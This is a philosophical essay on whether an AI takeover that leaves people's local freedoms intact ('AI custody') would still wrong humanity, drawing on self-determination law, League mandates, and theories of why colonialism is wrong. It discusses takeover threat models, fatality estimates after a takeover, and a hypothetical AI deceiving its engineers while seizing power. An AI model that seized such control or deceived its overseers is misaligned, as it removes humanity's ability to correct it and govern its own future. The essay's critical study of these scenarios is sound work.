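# Humanity's Right to Govern Its Own Future, and Its Loss Under AI Rule

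## What humanity could lose while individuals stay free

Self-determination is the right that peoples claim, in law and in political argument, to govern their shared affairs and decide their own future. Colonised peoples pressed that claim against European empires in the twentieth century, and many philosophers hold that foreign rule violates this right even when the foreigners govern well. Humanity as a whole has never had foreign rulers, but artificial intelligence raises the question of whether humanity could come under foreign rule, and whether it would then have the same complaint as colonised peoples. Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society may soon pass from humans to machines.

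Suppose an AI with aims its makers never intended gains control of the world's energy supply, weapons, scientific research and access to space. Nobody can switch it off or overrule it, but it leaves most of human life alone. People keep their homes, jobs and religions. They elect mayors and parliaments, and their courts still strike down bad laws. A city can build a tram line, and a country can raise its pension age. But humanity could not build a rival AI or settle Mars unless the AI agreed, even if every parliament on Earth voted to do so.

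AI custody is a condition in which humans survive, but an AI that they cannot remove or overrule decides the course of civilization. Local freedoms are the personal liberties and powers of local and national government that people might keep under it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An AI whose workings nobody could govern would not hold humanity in custody if it reliably gave way to human decisions, because humans would still be deciding civilization's course.

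An AI that seized power might leave some people alive, though some writers on AI risk think it overwhelmingly likely that everyone would die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a faint concern for humans might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them, and so might a bargain with some other power that cared about them. The notes put the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent. They estimate that about 35 per cent of people would die in the remaining cases, so the expected toll is roughly half of everyone alive.

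The notes put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85 per cent, but present their figures as guesses. One reader who accepted the outline of the reasoning would go no higher than 10 to 15 per cent. People could also survive without keeping their local freedoms, since an AI with only a faint concern for them might wreck the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. A takeover that leaves homes, courts and elections in place is at the gentle end of the possibilities. This makes it a good test, because any complaint people still have must be about something other than death or misery.

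### What disempowerment means

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the power to shape what happens to it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) shows that this loss does not follow simply from AI systems becoming powerful. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and leave everyone else healthier and more capable. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, but this is a reason to seek power-to. An argument that goes directly from this to human disempowerment switches from one sense of power to the other and leaves out what humans in particular would lose.

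Bales describes three such losses. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power. A basketball coach who drills a consenting team for its own good does not dominate the players, because the coach's power over them is legitimate. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to make a good daily life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

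People who keep their local freedoms under AI custody are hardly incapacitated, but they are almost completely disenfranchised. Whether the AI also dominates them depends on what domination requires. On a view that Bales draws from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, someone can dominate others by holding power over them, even without ever using it. The AI would then dominate everyone, because only its own aims would keep it from closing the courts at any time. Bales concentrates on power that AI systems actively exercise, and here they might exercise rather little.

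There is some reason to expect this mixture of losses. An AI has a motive to direct people's lives while it can benefit from their labour or their resistance could threaten it. Bales points out that a much stronger system might have neither reason to direct their lives, although it would also have one less reason to avoid harming them. It could still want the planet's resources, or the galaxy's, if its goals were large and long-term enough. Bales thinks the existing arguments that AI systems will have such goals, and the means to pursue them, are speculative.

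Bales's closest example to AI custody is a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. They might spare Earth out of a small concern for human autonomy, or because humans had weapons destructive enough to make an attack not worthwhile. Bales leaves partly open whether humanity is disempowered in this future. People there can still build a flourishing society, and how readily someone calls their position disempowerment depends on how undesirable they think it is. That judgment might depend, for instance, on whether the AI systems used the galaxy for something morally good. There is less doubt that humanity is disempowered where the AI also runs energy, weapons and research on Earth, because people then don't control even their own planet.

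Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean the loss of human influence, which can take any form from democratic consultation to the whims of a single human dictator. Someone could therefore agree that AI custody disenfranchises humanity and still doubt that humanity had ever governed itself.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, distinguishes permanent human disempowerment from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilization. Permanently disempowered humans may remain numerous and materially prosperous, but they have lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Because both losses are necessary, neither dependence on machines nor a temporary delegation of control amounts to permanent disempowerment. Meaningful influence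 requires working institutions through which people can shape the aims that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but people don't have to supervise everything an AI does.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the distinction between losing influence and losing it for good into symbols. H(t), a number between 0 and 1, stands for the effective influence that humans have at time t. Q stands for the probability that they avoid permanent loss, given some hazardous process F:

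Q = P(not E | F), where E is the permanent loss of meaningful human agency.

A low H with a high Q describes a bad period from which people will probably recover, whereas people with a high H and a low Q still have influence but will probably lose it forever. The scale for H is uncalibrated and doesn't show how people divide the influence among themselves, which matters a good deal to whether humanity governs itself. But on any sensible calibration, H under AI custody is near zero for the largest decisions, and the AI's control of weapons, energy and research blocks the obvious ways of raising it. Elections continue, which is an instance of what Sienicki and Sienicki describe as formal authority outlasting effective influence. This could happen through a sudden seizure of power or through gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one function after another until they can no longer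 take any of them back.

### Harms, wrongs and distinct wrongs

People who object to AI custody may mean that it is bad for human beings, that it wrongs them individually, or that it wrongs humanity as a group. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

Custody might not make individual people's lives worse. An AI that ran medical research well could leave most people healthier than they are now. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) concedes that losing control to AI would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but argues that it might make little difference to most individuals, because nearly all of them already have little say over the course of civilization. If that is right, harm to individuals is a weak objection to custody, at least where the AI rules mildly.

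Being worse off is different from being wronged, and either can happen without the other. An earthquake can ruin lives, but it wrongs nobody because a wrong requires someone with a duty, and often also someone they owe it to. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker, 2017) gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Whoever breaks the promise does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie in particular, because the help was due to her. *Why Colonialism is Wrong* (Renzo, 2019) describes a couple who disagree about how to raise their children, until an outsider forces them to do what one of them already wanted. That parent still has a complaint, because the parents had an interest in deciding together and the outsider overrode it.

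Under AI custody, individuals might have many complaints of their own. The AI may have deceived an engineer while gaining control, or taken a family's land for a power station. Each voter might also object that elections now decide less than they used to. The claim that custody wrongs humanity as a group adds a further complaint, which belongs to everyone together. The usual model is a people's right to govern itself, which does not reduce to its members' rights over their own lives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* explains. Even for colonised peoples, philosophers dispute who the victim is. Van Wietmarschen's *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses whether colonial rule denies equal terms to the colonised as individuals or to a collective agent that they form.

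Philosophers of colonialism test whether there is a further complaint by imagining colonialism without its other wrongs. Colonial powers murdered, tortured and enslaved people, and those acts are wrong wherever they happen. Renzo asks whether a colonial power's subjects would still have a legitimate objection if it did none of this and provided the benign government that colonialism's apologists describe. Renzo thinks they would, and compares such a power to a benevolent slave-master, whose kindness does not make slavery acceptable. If Renzo is right, colonialism involves a distinct wrong that remains without the murder, torture and enslavement. Not all philosophers agree, and Margaret Moore calls colonialism only "contingently unjust".

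A distinct wrong need not be the worst wrong in a case or the source of the others. Weltman (2026) defends this point in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* against Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan, who argue that the fundamental wrong of colonialism was the colonisers' belief that colonised adults could not manage their own lives. Weltman replies that some terrible colonial ventures began without that belief, such as Virginia, whose charter from James I called the native inhabitants savages but expected them to trade with the colonists in coin. More importantly, Weltman distinguishes between a wrong from which other serious wrongs derive and a wrong "per se", which is present in every instance of colonialism, including benign ones. A per se wrong need not be unique to colonialism.

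Weltman's distinctions also apply to AI custody. An AI might take control simply because control served its aims, without any low opinion of human judgement, and its custody could still be wrong in itself. The wrong also does not have to be unique to machines. In fact, an argument from the treatment of peoples to the treatment of humanity requires the two cases to share a wrong.

If an AI rose to power without killing, lying, stealing or using forced labour, and never interfered with what individuals do in their own lives, humans would still live in a civilization whose course the AI decides, and they could not change that. If they would have a legitimate objection to this situation, AI custody involves a wrong distinct from those other harms. That would not show how serious the wrong is, since it could be real and still trivial compared with a single death.

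### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that AI custody does wrong humanity in this way runs as follows.

1. Outsiders who permanently take over a people's shared future wrong that people, even if they rule well.
2. Humanity has the standing that grounds this claim.
3. Humanity has some control over its future that AI custody would take away.
4. Someone is answerable for the taking, and no valid consent excuses it.

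Therefore, AI custody wrongs humanity, and the wrong is not the sum of wrongs to individuals.

Premise 1 concerns peoples such as the Algerians under French rule, and the words "even if they rule well" set aside the harms of bad rule. Premise 2 extends the claim from peoples to the species. It requires humanity to have enough "standing", which means whatever entitles a people to object, whether that is organisation, a shared life or something else. Premise 3 is partly historical, since nobody can take away control that humanity never had.

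Premise 4 distinguishes a wrong from a misfortune. Its clause about consent matters because some people are already considering a handover, a deliberate transfer of control over humanity's future to an AI they believe is benevolent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who sees no alternative to permanent disempowerment under such an AI, and who thinks it much better than everyone dying, the outcome he fears most.

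Someone who denies premise 1 thinks that a people can't still have a complaint against outsiders who govern it well and respect every member's rights. Someone who denies premise 2 thinks that humanity is too loose a collection of persons and peoples to have a complaint of its own, even if they have theirs. Someone who denies premise 3 thinks that nobody, or nobody who could count as humanity, was steering civilization before the AI took over. Someone who denies premise 4 thinks either that custody would be a disaster nobody is to blame for, like an asteroid strike, or that humanity could validly agree to it.

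## Self-determination in international law, for peoples and for humankind

Self-determination took about half a century to become a legal right. The states that founded the League of Nations after the First World War left it out of the League's Covenant. In 1920 jurists advising the League on the Åland Islands, whose Swedish-speaking inhabitants wanted to leave Finland for Sweden, concluded that self-determination mattered in political thought but was not yet a rule of international law. The United Nations Charter of 1945 went further by basing friendly relations among nations on respect for "the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples" (Article 1(2)). But a guiding principle is weaker than a right that a people can claim, and several signatories still ruled large empires.

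In Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly (1960) declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic ...". A United Nations survey of practice notes that the preamble refers to Article 1(2) of the Charter only implicitly. Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored the declaration. Eighty-nine states voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The Soviet Union, which had first raised the matter, proposed an amendment to add a deadline. In the United Nations record of the meeting, one of the declaration's drafters asks the Soviet delegate to withdraw the amendment, saying that only the date was new. The final text calls for "immediate steps" but sets no deadline.

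Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states by themselves. The right became binding through two treaties of 1966, the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, which open with the same article. That article repeats the 1960 formula almost word for word and requires states that join the covenants to respect the right and promote its realisation. In 1970 the Assembly adopted Resolution 2625, a declaration on friendly relations, without a vote. Under the declaration, peoples determine their political status "without external interference", and every state has a duty to respect their right to do so.

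The International Court of Justice has since strengthened the right's standing. In 2019 it gave an advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had detached from its colony of Mauritius three years before Mauritian independence. The court found that Resolution 1514 reflected a right in customary law, the law that arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The detachment was not based on the free and genuine will of the people concerned, so Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. In 2024, advising on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, the court held that in cases of foreign occupation like this one, self-determination is a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can set aside. Unlike judgments, advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great authority on what the law already requires.

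### Who holds the right and who owes the duty

None of these texts defines a people. The right to self-determination belongs most clearly to the inhabitants of a colony, taken together within its borders, and to people under foreign occupation. The whole population of an existing state also counts as a people. Regions and minorities have a much weaker claim, because Resolution 1514 condemns attempts to break up a country's unity or territory. Indigenous peoples have a right of self-determination under a 2007 UN declaration, which supports autonomy in their own affairs but does not authorise them to divide a state.

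A people holds the right to self-determination as a group. In 1988 the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears individuals' complaints under the civil and political covenant, considered the case of Ivan Kitok, a Sami man in Sweden who had lost his reindeer-herding rights. The committee held that Kitok could not, as an individual, claim to be the victim of a violation of self-determination, because the covenant gives that right to peoples. It examined his complaint under the article on minority cultures instead. The law therefore recognises a right that no member of a group can assert alone, and humanity would need a right of this kind.

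The duty to respect self-determination falls on states. Resolution 1514 addresses "All States", and Resolution 2625 refers to "every State". The International Court of Justice treats the duty as owed to the international community as a whole, so any state has a legal interest in seeing that others fulfil it.

Lawyers distinguish external self-determination, which concerns a people's political status, such as whether it forms its own state or joins another, from internal self-determination, which means a people governing itself within a state. In its 1998 advisory opinion on whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, the Supreme Court of Canada held that peoples normally exercise their right internally. A right to secede arises at most for colonised peoples, for peoples under foreign domination and perhaps for peoples whom a state shuts out of government. Quebecers, who had held the highest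 offices in Canada, belonged to none of these groups.

Under AI custody, a country would keep much of its internal self-determination, but no vote could free it from the AI's authority. In existing practice, a territory can hold local elections and still not count as self-governing. Bermuda elects its own parliament and runs most of its domestic affairs, but Britain remains responsible for its defence and foreign relations, and the UN still lists it as a non-self-governing territory.

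### The "sacred trust"

International law once had an institution that resembled AI custody. After the First World War, the victorious powers governed Germany's former colonies and the Ottoman Empire's former Arab provinces under League of Nations mandates, without formally annexing them. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and made their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation". It placed them under the tutelage of "advanced nations" acting on the League's behalf.

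The amount of tutelage depended on how advanced the League's founders thought each people was. They provisionally recognised communities in the former Ottoman lands as independent nations that needed advice and assistance until they could stand alone. Iraq left the system in 1932. South Africa could run South West Africa, now Namibia, almost as part of its own territory. Every mandatory power had to report annually to a commission in Geneva. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about.

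UN trusteeship replaced the mandates after 1945 and covered eleven territories. The Charter required the governing powers to promote the inhabitants' "political, economic, social, and educational advancement" and their progress towards self-government or independence. The UN could receive petitions directly and send its own missions. The last trust territory, Palau, became independent in 1994. Article 73 of the Charter also used the phrase "sacred trust" for colonies outside the system, but provided much weaker supervision for them.

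A mandatory power ruled people who had not chosen it and could not vote it out, supposedly for their own good. AI custody would have the same basic form, although an AI with unintended aims might have no interest in anyone's good. The mandatory power also answered to an outside body and its trust was supposed to end, whereas the AI would answer to nobody and its rule would have no purpose that required it to stop.

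Namibia's history suggests how much those safeguards depended on power. South Africa refused to place the territory under trusteeship and extended apartheid to it. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. In 1971 the International Court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal and that the trust's ultimate objective had been the self-determination and independence of the peoples concerned. South Africa did not leave until 1990, after a long war and years of diplomatic pressure. Neither would have much effect on a ruler that controlled the world's weapons and energy.

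### Unreadiness, and a ruler that really is better

Resolution 1514 rejected the reasoning behind tutelage. Under its third paragraph, inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The list closely follows the one in the Charter's trusteeship chapter, so the Assembly was refusing to let the trustees' own tests of readiness delay independence. The Assembly also demanded the transfer of all powers to dependent peoples "without any conditions or reservations".

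The word "pretext" can be read narrowly, to mean that the Assembly objected only to bad faith. Colonial governments judged for themselves whether their subjects were ready, and had a strong incentive to keep deciding they were not. Some had also done little to prepare them. When the Belgian Congo became independent in June 1960, it had only a handful of university graduates. On this reading, the resolution would not apply to an honest and competent ruler.

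But the words "never" and "without any conditions" point to a broader rule, and so does the timing. Within weeks of independence, the Congo had suffered an army mutiny and the secession of its richest province. Six days after adopting Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly resolved to keep the Congo on its agenda. The delegates had a current example of how badly independence could go for an unprepared country, and they still refused to make readiness a condition. The International Court similarly held in its 2024 opinion that an occupying power cannot attach conditions to a people's right to self-determination.

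The rule allows some forms of government by outsiders. In 1999, after the people of East Timor voted to separate from Indonesia, the Security Council gave a UN administration full legislative and executive power over the territory. Its foreign administrators had more authority than many colonial governors had, but they were carrying out a decision the Timorese had already made, and they gave up power at independence in 2002. Resolution 1541 also allows a people to choose to remain linked to a larger state.

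An AI might claim the right to rule because it would govern better than humans. Under Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant, however, the justification for placing a people under tutelage was their supposed inability to stand alone. The resources and experience of the advanced nations only helped decide who the tutor should be. Nobody argued that a self-governing country like Denmark should come under mandate because Britain had better engineers. Governing more skilfully than any human parliament would therefore not be enough to meet even the standard of 1919. The AI's defenders would also have to argue that humanity cannot stand by itself, perhaps because it cannot be trusted with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or further AI systems.

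If the rule of 1960 extended to humanity, that claim would fail as well. Whether the rule should extend that far depends on the reason for it. One possible reason is that rulers had so often made false and self-serving claims about their subjects' incapacity that it was better to ignore all such claims, even if a few were true. This reason is weaker if people can verify that an AI is competent and has no selfish motive. Another possible reason is that a people is entitled to run its own affairs even when it runs them badly, which would make the ruler's competence irrelevant. The text of Resolution 1514 is compatible with either reason, and choosing between them is part of the philosophical debate about why colonial rule is wrong.

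### Humankind as a holder of rights

So far the holders of the right have been peoples, each with outsiders who might rule it. The Brazilian judge Cançado Trindade, in *Humankind as a Subject of International Law*, argues that humankind has also become a subject of the law, able to hold rights in its own name. He thinks it now exists alongside states, international organisations and individuals, and does not expect it to replace states. Humankind here means all members of the species, including future generations. It differs from "humanity" in the sense of humaneness, which courts invoke when they condemn cruel treatment.

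Part of the evidence comes from criminal law. In 1996 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had shot prisoners near Srebrenica. As Cançado Trindade recounts, the judges held that the victims of crimes against humanity include humanity itself as well as the people attacked. A year later, in the *Tadić* case, the tribunal again described these crimes as crimes against humanity as a whole.

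These rulings give only modest support to a right of humankind. Calling humanity the victim of a massacre explains why the crime concerns everyone and deserves severe punishment, but both can be true without humanity holding rights as a group. The offence is also always an atrocity against particular people, and an AI that took control gently and left people their local freedoms might commit no such atrocity.

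The treaties provide better evidence. States have described parts of the world's cultural and natural heritage as belonging to mankind, and environmental treaties appeal to mankind's common interests. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea goes furthest. It gives "mankind as a whole" all rights in the mineral resources of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and created the International Seabed Authority to act on mankind's behalf. This binding treaty explicitly gives humankind a right, but it is a right to minerals, and a group can own something in common without having any right to govern itself.

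Humankind also needs someone to act for it. Cançado Trindade acknowledges that a subject of law generally has the capacity to act as well as rights and duties, and humankind's capacity is only beginning to emerge. The Seabed Authority is the most advanced form of representation so far, despite its shortcomings. Sompong Sucharitkul, a Thai jurist whom Cançado Trindade cites, proposed that the international community could represent humanity more generally. Living people could also act for future generations.

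Cançado Trindade argues that humankind keeps its legal standing even while it is weakly represented, just as children keep their rights even though they need help to exercise them. The history of self-determination supports this argument. The people of Namibia had a right to self-determination even though they could not sue South Africa at the International Court of Justice, where only states can bring cases. Ethiopia and Liberia had to try on their behalf.

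The comparison with children is awkward in one respect, because children have guardians. The League's founders justified tutelage by treating whole peoples as wards who had not yet grown up, and an AI could claim to be humankind's guardian in the same way. Cançado Trindade wants humankind to be represented so that it can vindicate its rights, and a guardian who overrode those rights would defeat that purpose. But this answers the objection only if self-government is one of those rights. The common concerns he lists are disarmament, human rights, environmental protection and the eradication of poverty, and a benevolent AI might serve all of them better than the world's governments do.

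The International Court of Justice has been cautious about giving humankind rights of its own. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules. Under that opinion, states owe the duties and humankind does not become a claimant alongside them.

### The draft declaration of 2015

A right of humanity to choose its own future exists in draft. In June 2015 President François Hollande of France commissioned a declaration of the rights of humanity to prepare for the Paris climate conference. The *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'humanité* (Lepage, 2015), delivered that September, contains four principles, six rights and six duties. Article 10 gives humanity a right to free choice in determining its destiny. Humanity exercises this right by taking the long term into account in its collective choices, including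 the natural rhythms of human life and of ecosystems.

The draft defines humanity as all human individuals and organisations, across past, present and future generations. It gives past generations no rights directly, though the living have a duty to preserve what those generations left. *Le moment de la Déclaration universelle des droits de l'humanité est venu* (Lepage, 2018) quotes a foreword by Jean-Paul Laborde that describes the declaration's subject as rights that are more than the sum of each person's. Article 10 resembles the right of a people under the covenants in this respect, except that its holder is the whole species.

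Article 10 by itself might not rule out AI custody. If humanity exercises its right by considering the long term, a far-sighted AI could claim to exercise that right on humanity's behalf better than governments that rarely look past the next election. Lepage's commentary mostly rules out this reading, because it requires democratic conditions for the choice and says that humanity can secure the right only by democratic means. It also contrasts human time with the pace of technology and financial markets, and argues that people need the means to cope with the world's acceleration. That concern applies easily to AI, although the drafters were mainly worried about climate change, the loss of species and damage to land and oceans.

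The draft also spreads responsibility more widely than Resolution 1514 does. States have the primary responsibility, but Lepage includes companies, local authorities and individuals among the present generations who owe duties to humanity. Article 14 requires those generations to direct scientific and technical progress towards the preservation and health of humans and other species. An AI company could breach this duty by building a system it could not control, but the system itself would have no duties under the draft once it was in power.

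None of this is binding law. Lepage chose the form of a declaration because states would adopt it more readily than a treaty, and reassured them that the text left their sovereignty intact. France sent it to the UN in April 2016. By 2018, Lepage reports, about ten cities, some thirty companies and other economic organisations, and many bar associations had signed it. The Comoros was the first state to sign it. In 2025, the Association des Amis de la Déclaration des droits de l'Humanité still only hoped to have it adopted, and said that even then it would not bind states (*La Déclaration Universelle des Droits de l'Humanité*, prepared for a conference in Geneva).

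As Lepage points out, a declaration can later become law if states repeat its principles until they become custom, or copy them into a treaty, as they did when the 1959 declaration on the rights of the child was followed by the 1989 convention. Resolution 1514 was also not binding at first. But it passed the General Assembly without opposition, at a time when colonies were becoming states every few months, and the 2015 draft has no comparable support.

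### What the existing law would cover

If an AI took control of the world now, the world's many peoples would have the best legal arguments against it. Swedes and Kenyans, for example, each have a right to determine their political status without external interference, and the UN General Assembly condemned alien domination with no exception for rulers who govern well. The old trusteeship system would offer the AI no precedent, because Article 78 of the UN Charter excludes territories that have become UN members, and almost every country is now a member.

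Those arguments cover less of what humanity would lose beyond any people's territory. No people has a right of self-determination over Mars, for example. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and forbids states to claim territory there. If the AI stopped everyone from leaving Earth, humankind as a whole would bear the loss, but the treaty gives it no institution for deciding what to do in space and no remedy against anyone who stops it from acting there.

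Also, no rule of self-determination requires an AI ruler to give power back. These texts place duties on states because their drafters expected a people's outside rulers to be other states. An AI would be neither a state nor a party to any treaty. States could still breach their own duties by helping an AI into power or failing to prevent its rise.

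## Why good rule by outsiders may still wrong a people

Some colonial reformers wanted the benign colony that Renzo imagines, without murder, torture or enslavement. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) describes campaigners who fought lynching and forced labour but accepted empire. One French critic of forced labour wrote in 1934 that people who believed in the justice of colonisation had all the more reason to purify it. If these campaigners had succeeded, what objection could a colony's subjects still have had to its rule?

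Stilz concludes that the moral problem with colonial rule lies in the continuing relationship between ruler and ruled, however it began. Conquest does not set colonies apart, because force created most other states too. France conquered Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century, and few people think it must now give them up. If Stilz is right, an AI that came to power without bloodshed could still be wronging the people under it decades later. Stilz compares three explanations of what was wrong with the colonial relationship: unjust government, the lack of a vote, and institutions that subjects could not affirm as their own.

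### Good government without self-government

On the instrumentalist view, colonised peoples had a claim to independence because their rulers treated them unjustly. The Congo Free State, which was the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium until 1908, fits this explanation. Its officials held men's families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber, and up to half of the inhabitants died. Allen Buchanan, Stilz's example of a contemporary instrumentalist, counts a government as legitimate if it respects basic human rights and does a credible job of protecting them. These rights include life, subsistence, due process and freedom of religion and expression. In his theory, a people has no right to break away from such a government.

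If good government were enough for a right to rule, a benign colonial government would have that right. Its subjects would have no more reason to object to a governor from Paris than to a president from their own capital, provided the courts worked equally well. In Morales-Gálvez's interview *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (2021), Stilz asks what would then stop a just state from extending its borders. On this view, such a state could annex the territory it occupied after a just war, as long as it violated nobody's rights in doing so.

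Stilz argues that instrumentalists treat people only as "takers" of political institutions, who receive security and justice from them, when people are also "makers", with an interest in deciding together how to order their collective life. Having created their institutions may matter as much to them as having good ones. A committed instrumentalist can reject this and hold that a truly benevolent empire wrongs nobody. Stilz concedes that this position is possible, but relies on most people finding such an empire objectionable.

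Someone can also value self-government highly without thinking it good in itself. *National Self-Determination* (Margalit and Raz, 1990) describes it as a group determining its fortunes and the course of its development through its own actions, which is nearly what AI custody takes away. But the paper justifies self-government instrumentally, mainly by the link between a group's prosperity and its members' well-being. On this view, people would have a much weaker objection to an outsider who looked after the group and its members just as well.

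An instrumentalist has to conclude that an AI with custody of civilization does no wrong as long as it behaves well. People might fear that it will behave badly later, but that is still a fear of bad government. Buchanan's theory has two further conditions that complicate this conclusion. A regime is illegitimate if it arose by unjustly destroying or displacing a legitimate state, and a government is fully legitimate only if it uses democratic procedures where the institutions for them exist. The AI has left every state in place, but it has put itself above existing democratic institutions. Stilz doubts that the rule against displacing a legitimate state follows from a concern for human rights. The rule makes more sense as a protection for the people who made the state.

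### A vote in someone else's country

On the democratic view, colonialism was wrong because its subjects had no vote. An independent India in the 1890s might not have protected human rights any better than the British did, but under British rule Indians had almost no say in their laws. Many democrats think this is wrong in itself, because excluding people from the vote marks them as inferior or gives them reason to suspect that their interests count for less.

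Stilz tests this explanation with an invented case. In 2011 France helped Libyan rebels against Muammar Gaddafi. Stilz imagines that France had instead overthrown Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same rights as every other French citizen. No Libyan would lack a vote or be a second-class citizen, but Libyans might still want a political community of their own, and Stilz thinks the annexation would wrong them. A referendum of French and Libyans together would not right the wrong, because the French could decide the result by themselves. Anyone who insists that the Libyans should vote separately is already treating them as a group with a claim of its own, because a person's right to vote doesn't determine which other people that person should vote with.

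The Libyans' complaint can't be that each of them has lost influence. One voter among six million has almost no chance of deciding an election, and one among seventy million has hardly less. Yet the annexation still seems to take something from them. This counts against the argument that most individuals would lose little under AI custody because they already have so little say.

Ireland and Algeria are the nearest real cases. Ireland elected members of the Westminster parliament from 1801 until most of it became independent in 1922, and France extended full citizenship and the vote to Algerian men and women in the 1950s. But France did so during a war in which its army tortured prisoners, and Miller notes in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* that British policy in nineteenth-century Ireland was at its worst responsible for mass starvation. Miller doubts, however, that the Irish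 republicans of 1916 could have pointed to persistent violations of basic rights in their own time. An instrumentalist can still explain much of what happened in both countries by pointing to these abuses, so the argument has to rest mostly on the imaginary Libya.

A democrat can object to AI custody because people elect their own governments but have no vote on what the AI does with the world's energy or weapons. The AI could fix this as France does in the Libyan example, by setting up a world parliament to settle these matters, with one vote for each human and one for each of fifty billion AI systems. Humans would have equal votes but would lose whenever the AI systems voted together. Even if AI systems deserved the vote, humans could object that they had never agreed to merge with this electorate, and the democratic view cannot explain that objection.

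Pettit's account of domination implies that an AI's power is objectionable even when unused. He thinks democratic control is enough to reconcile a state's power with its citizens' freedom. Stilz disagrees in the interview, because voters can control a state's power while a permanent minority finds that it bears no relation to the minority's values and priorities. Humans in the mixed parliament would be in that position.

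### Institutions people can affirm as their own

Stilz prefers what she calls the associative view, that colonialism was wrong because subject peoples could not affirm the institutions their rulers imposed on them. The idea comes from Hegel, who thought that freedom has two sides. Good laws secure the objective side by protecting people's rights. The subjective side requires that the people who sustain a state experience doing so as their own activity, not as work for an alien power.

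Officials can't run a state alone. It works because millions of people obey its laws, pay its taxes, vote and help its police, mostly without being forced, and because they expect others to do the same. Stilz follows the philosopher Christopher Kutz in treating this as joint action, in which each person does a part because "we" are doing something together. So citizens who willingly do their parts are the makers of their state in a fairly literal sense.

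On this view, a state has a claim to rule a people if it meets two conditions. It must be minimally just, meaning that it protects basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions. Its citizens must also, by and large, actually affirm their political cooperation. A few dissenters, such as anarchists, cannot veto the state by withholding consent, because everyone has a duty to live under some minimally just authority.

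Citizens who affirm their state have a reason to care about it beyond the services it provides. Stilz contrasts them with Albert Einstein, who reportedly likened his relationship with his state to that with a life insurance company. A tourist in Brazil is in much the same position as Einstein. If Argentina annexed Brazil and governed it well, the tourist would lose nothing important, but a Brazilian who valued the country's shared project would lose something important.

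Stilz predicts that most citizens would protest at a benevolent annexation, even if few think about their state in this way and most ignore politics altogether. She compares them to university staff who skip meetings and couldn't name all the deans, but would still be upset if another university absorbed theirs, even on identical terms of employment. Stilz admits that if most citizens wouldn't mind annexation, the objection to a reformed empire would be much weaker. The associative view therefore rests partly on a factual claim about what people value.

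Miller thinks the view gives too much weight to people's actual attitudes. If people may reject a just state because they cannot affirm it, any group that lives in one place could announce that it prefers its own state, and countries would start to break up. Miller instead explains the Irish claim by a shared and distinctly anti-British political identity, which a people can have even while its rulers prevent it from governing itself. But Stilz limits such claims to groups with a territory, representative practices and the capacity to build just institutions. Fragmentation is also less of a worry under AI custody, because a complaint from all of humanity would not divide any country. This leaves open whether humanity has enough shared political life to have such a complaint.

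If it does, then on the associative view, AI custody is wrong wherever most people cannot bring themselves to affirm it. Stilz warns that a group whose only grievance is alienation, such as Scottish or Québécois separatists, has a weaker claim than one that also suffers oppression or lacks representation. The weaker claim can justify imposing moderate burdens on others, and may call for a federal arrangement instead of independence. A claim is stronger when the group has good reason to feel alienated. Stilz compares a colonised people to the wife of a reformed alcoholic, who may reasonably want to leave even though her husband is now sober and loving.

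Humanity would fall between these cases. People's basic rights would be safe, but nobody would represent them in the AI's largest decisions, so they would have more to complain about than the Scots do. If the AI had also lied to its makers or killed people on its way to power, people would have the same kind of reason to feel alienated as the alcoholic's wife, even if the AI had behaved perfectly ever since.

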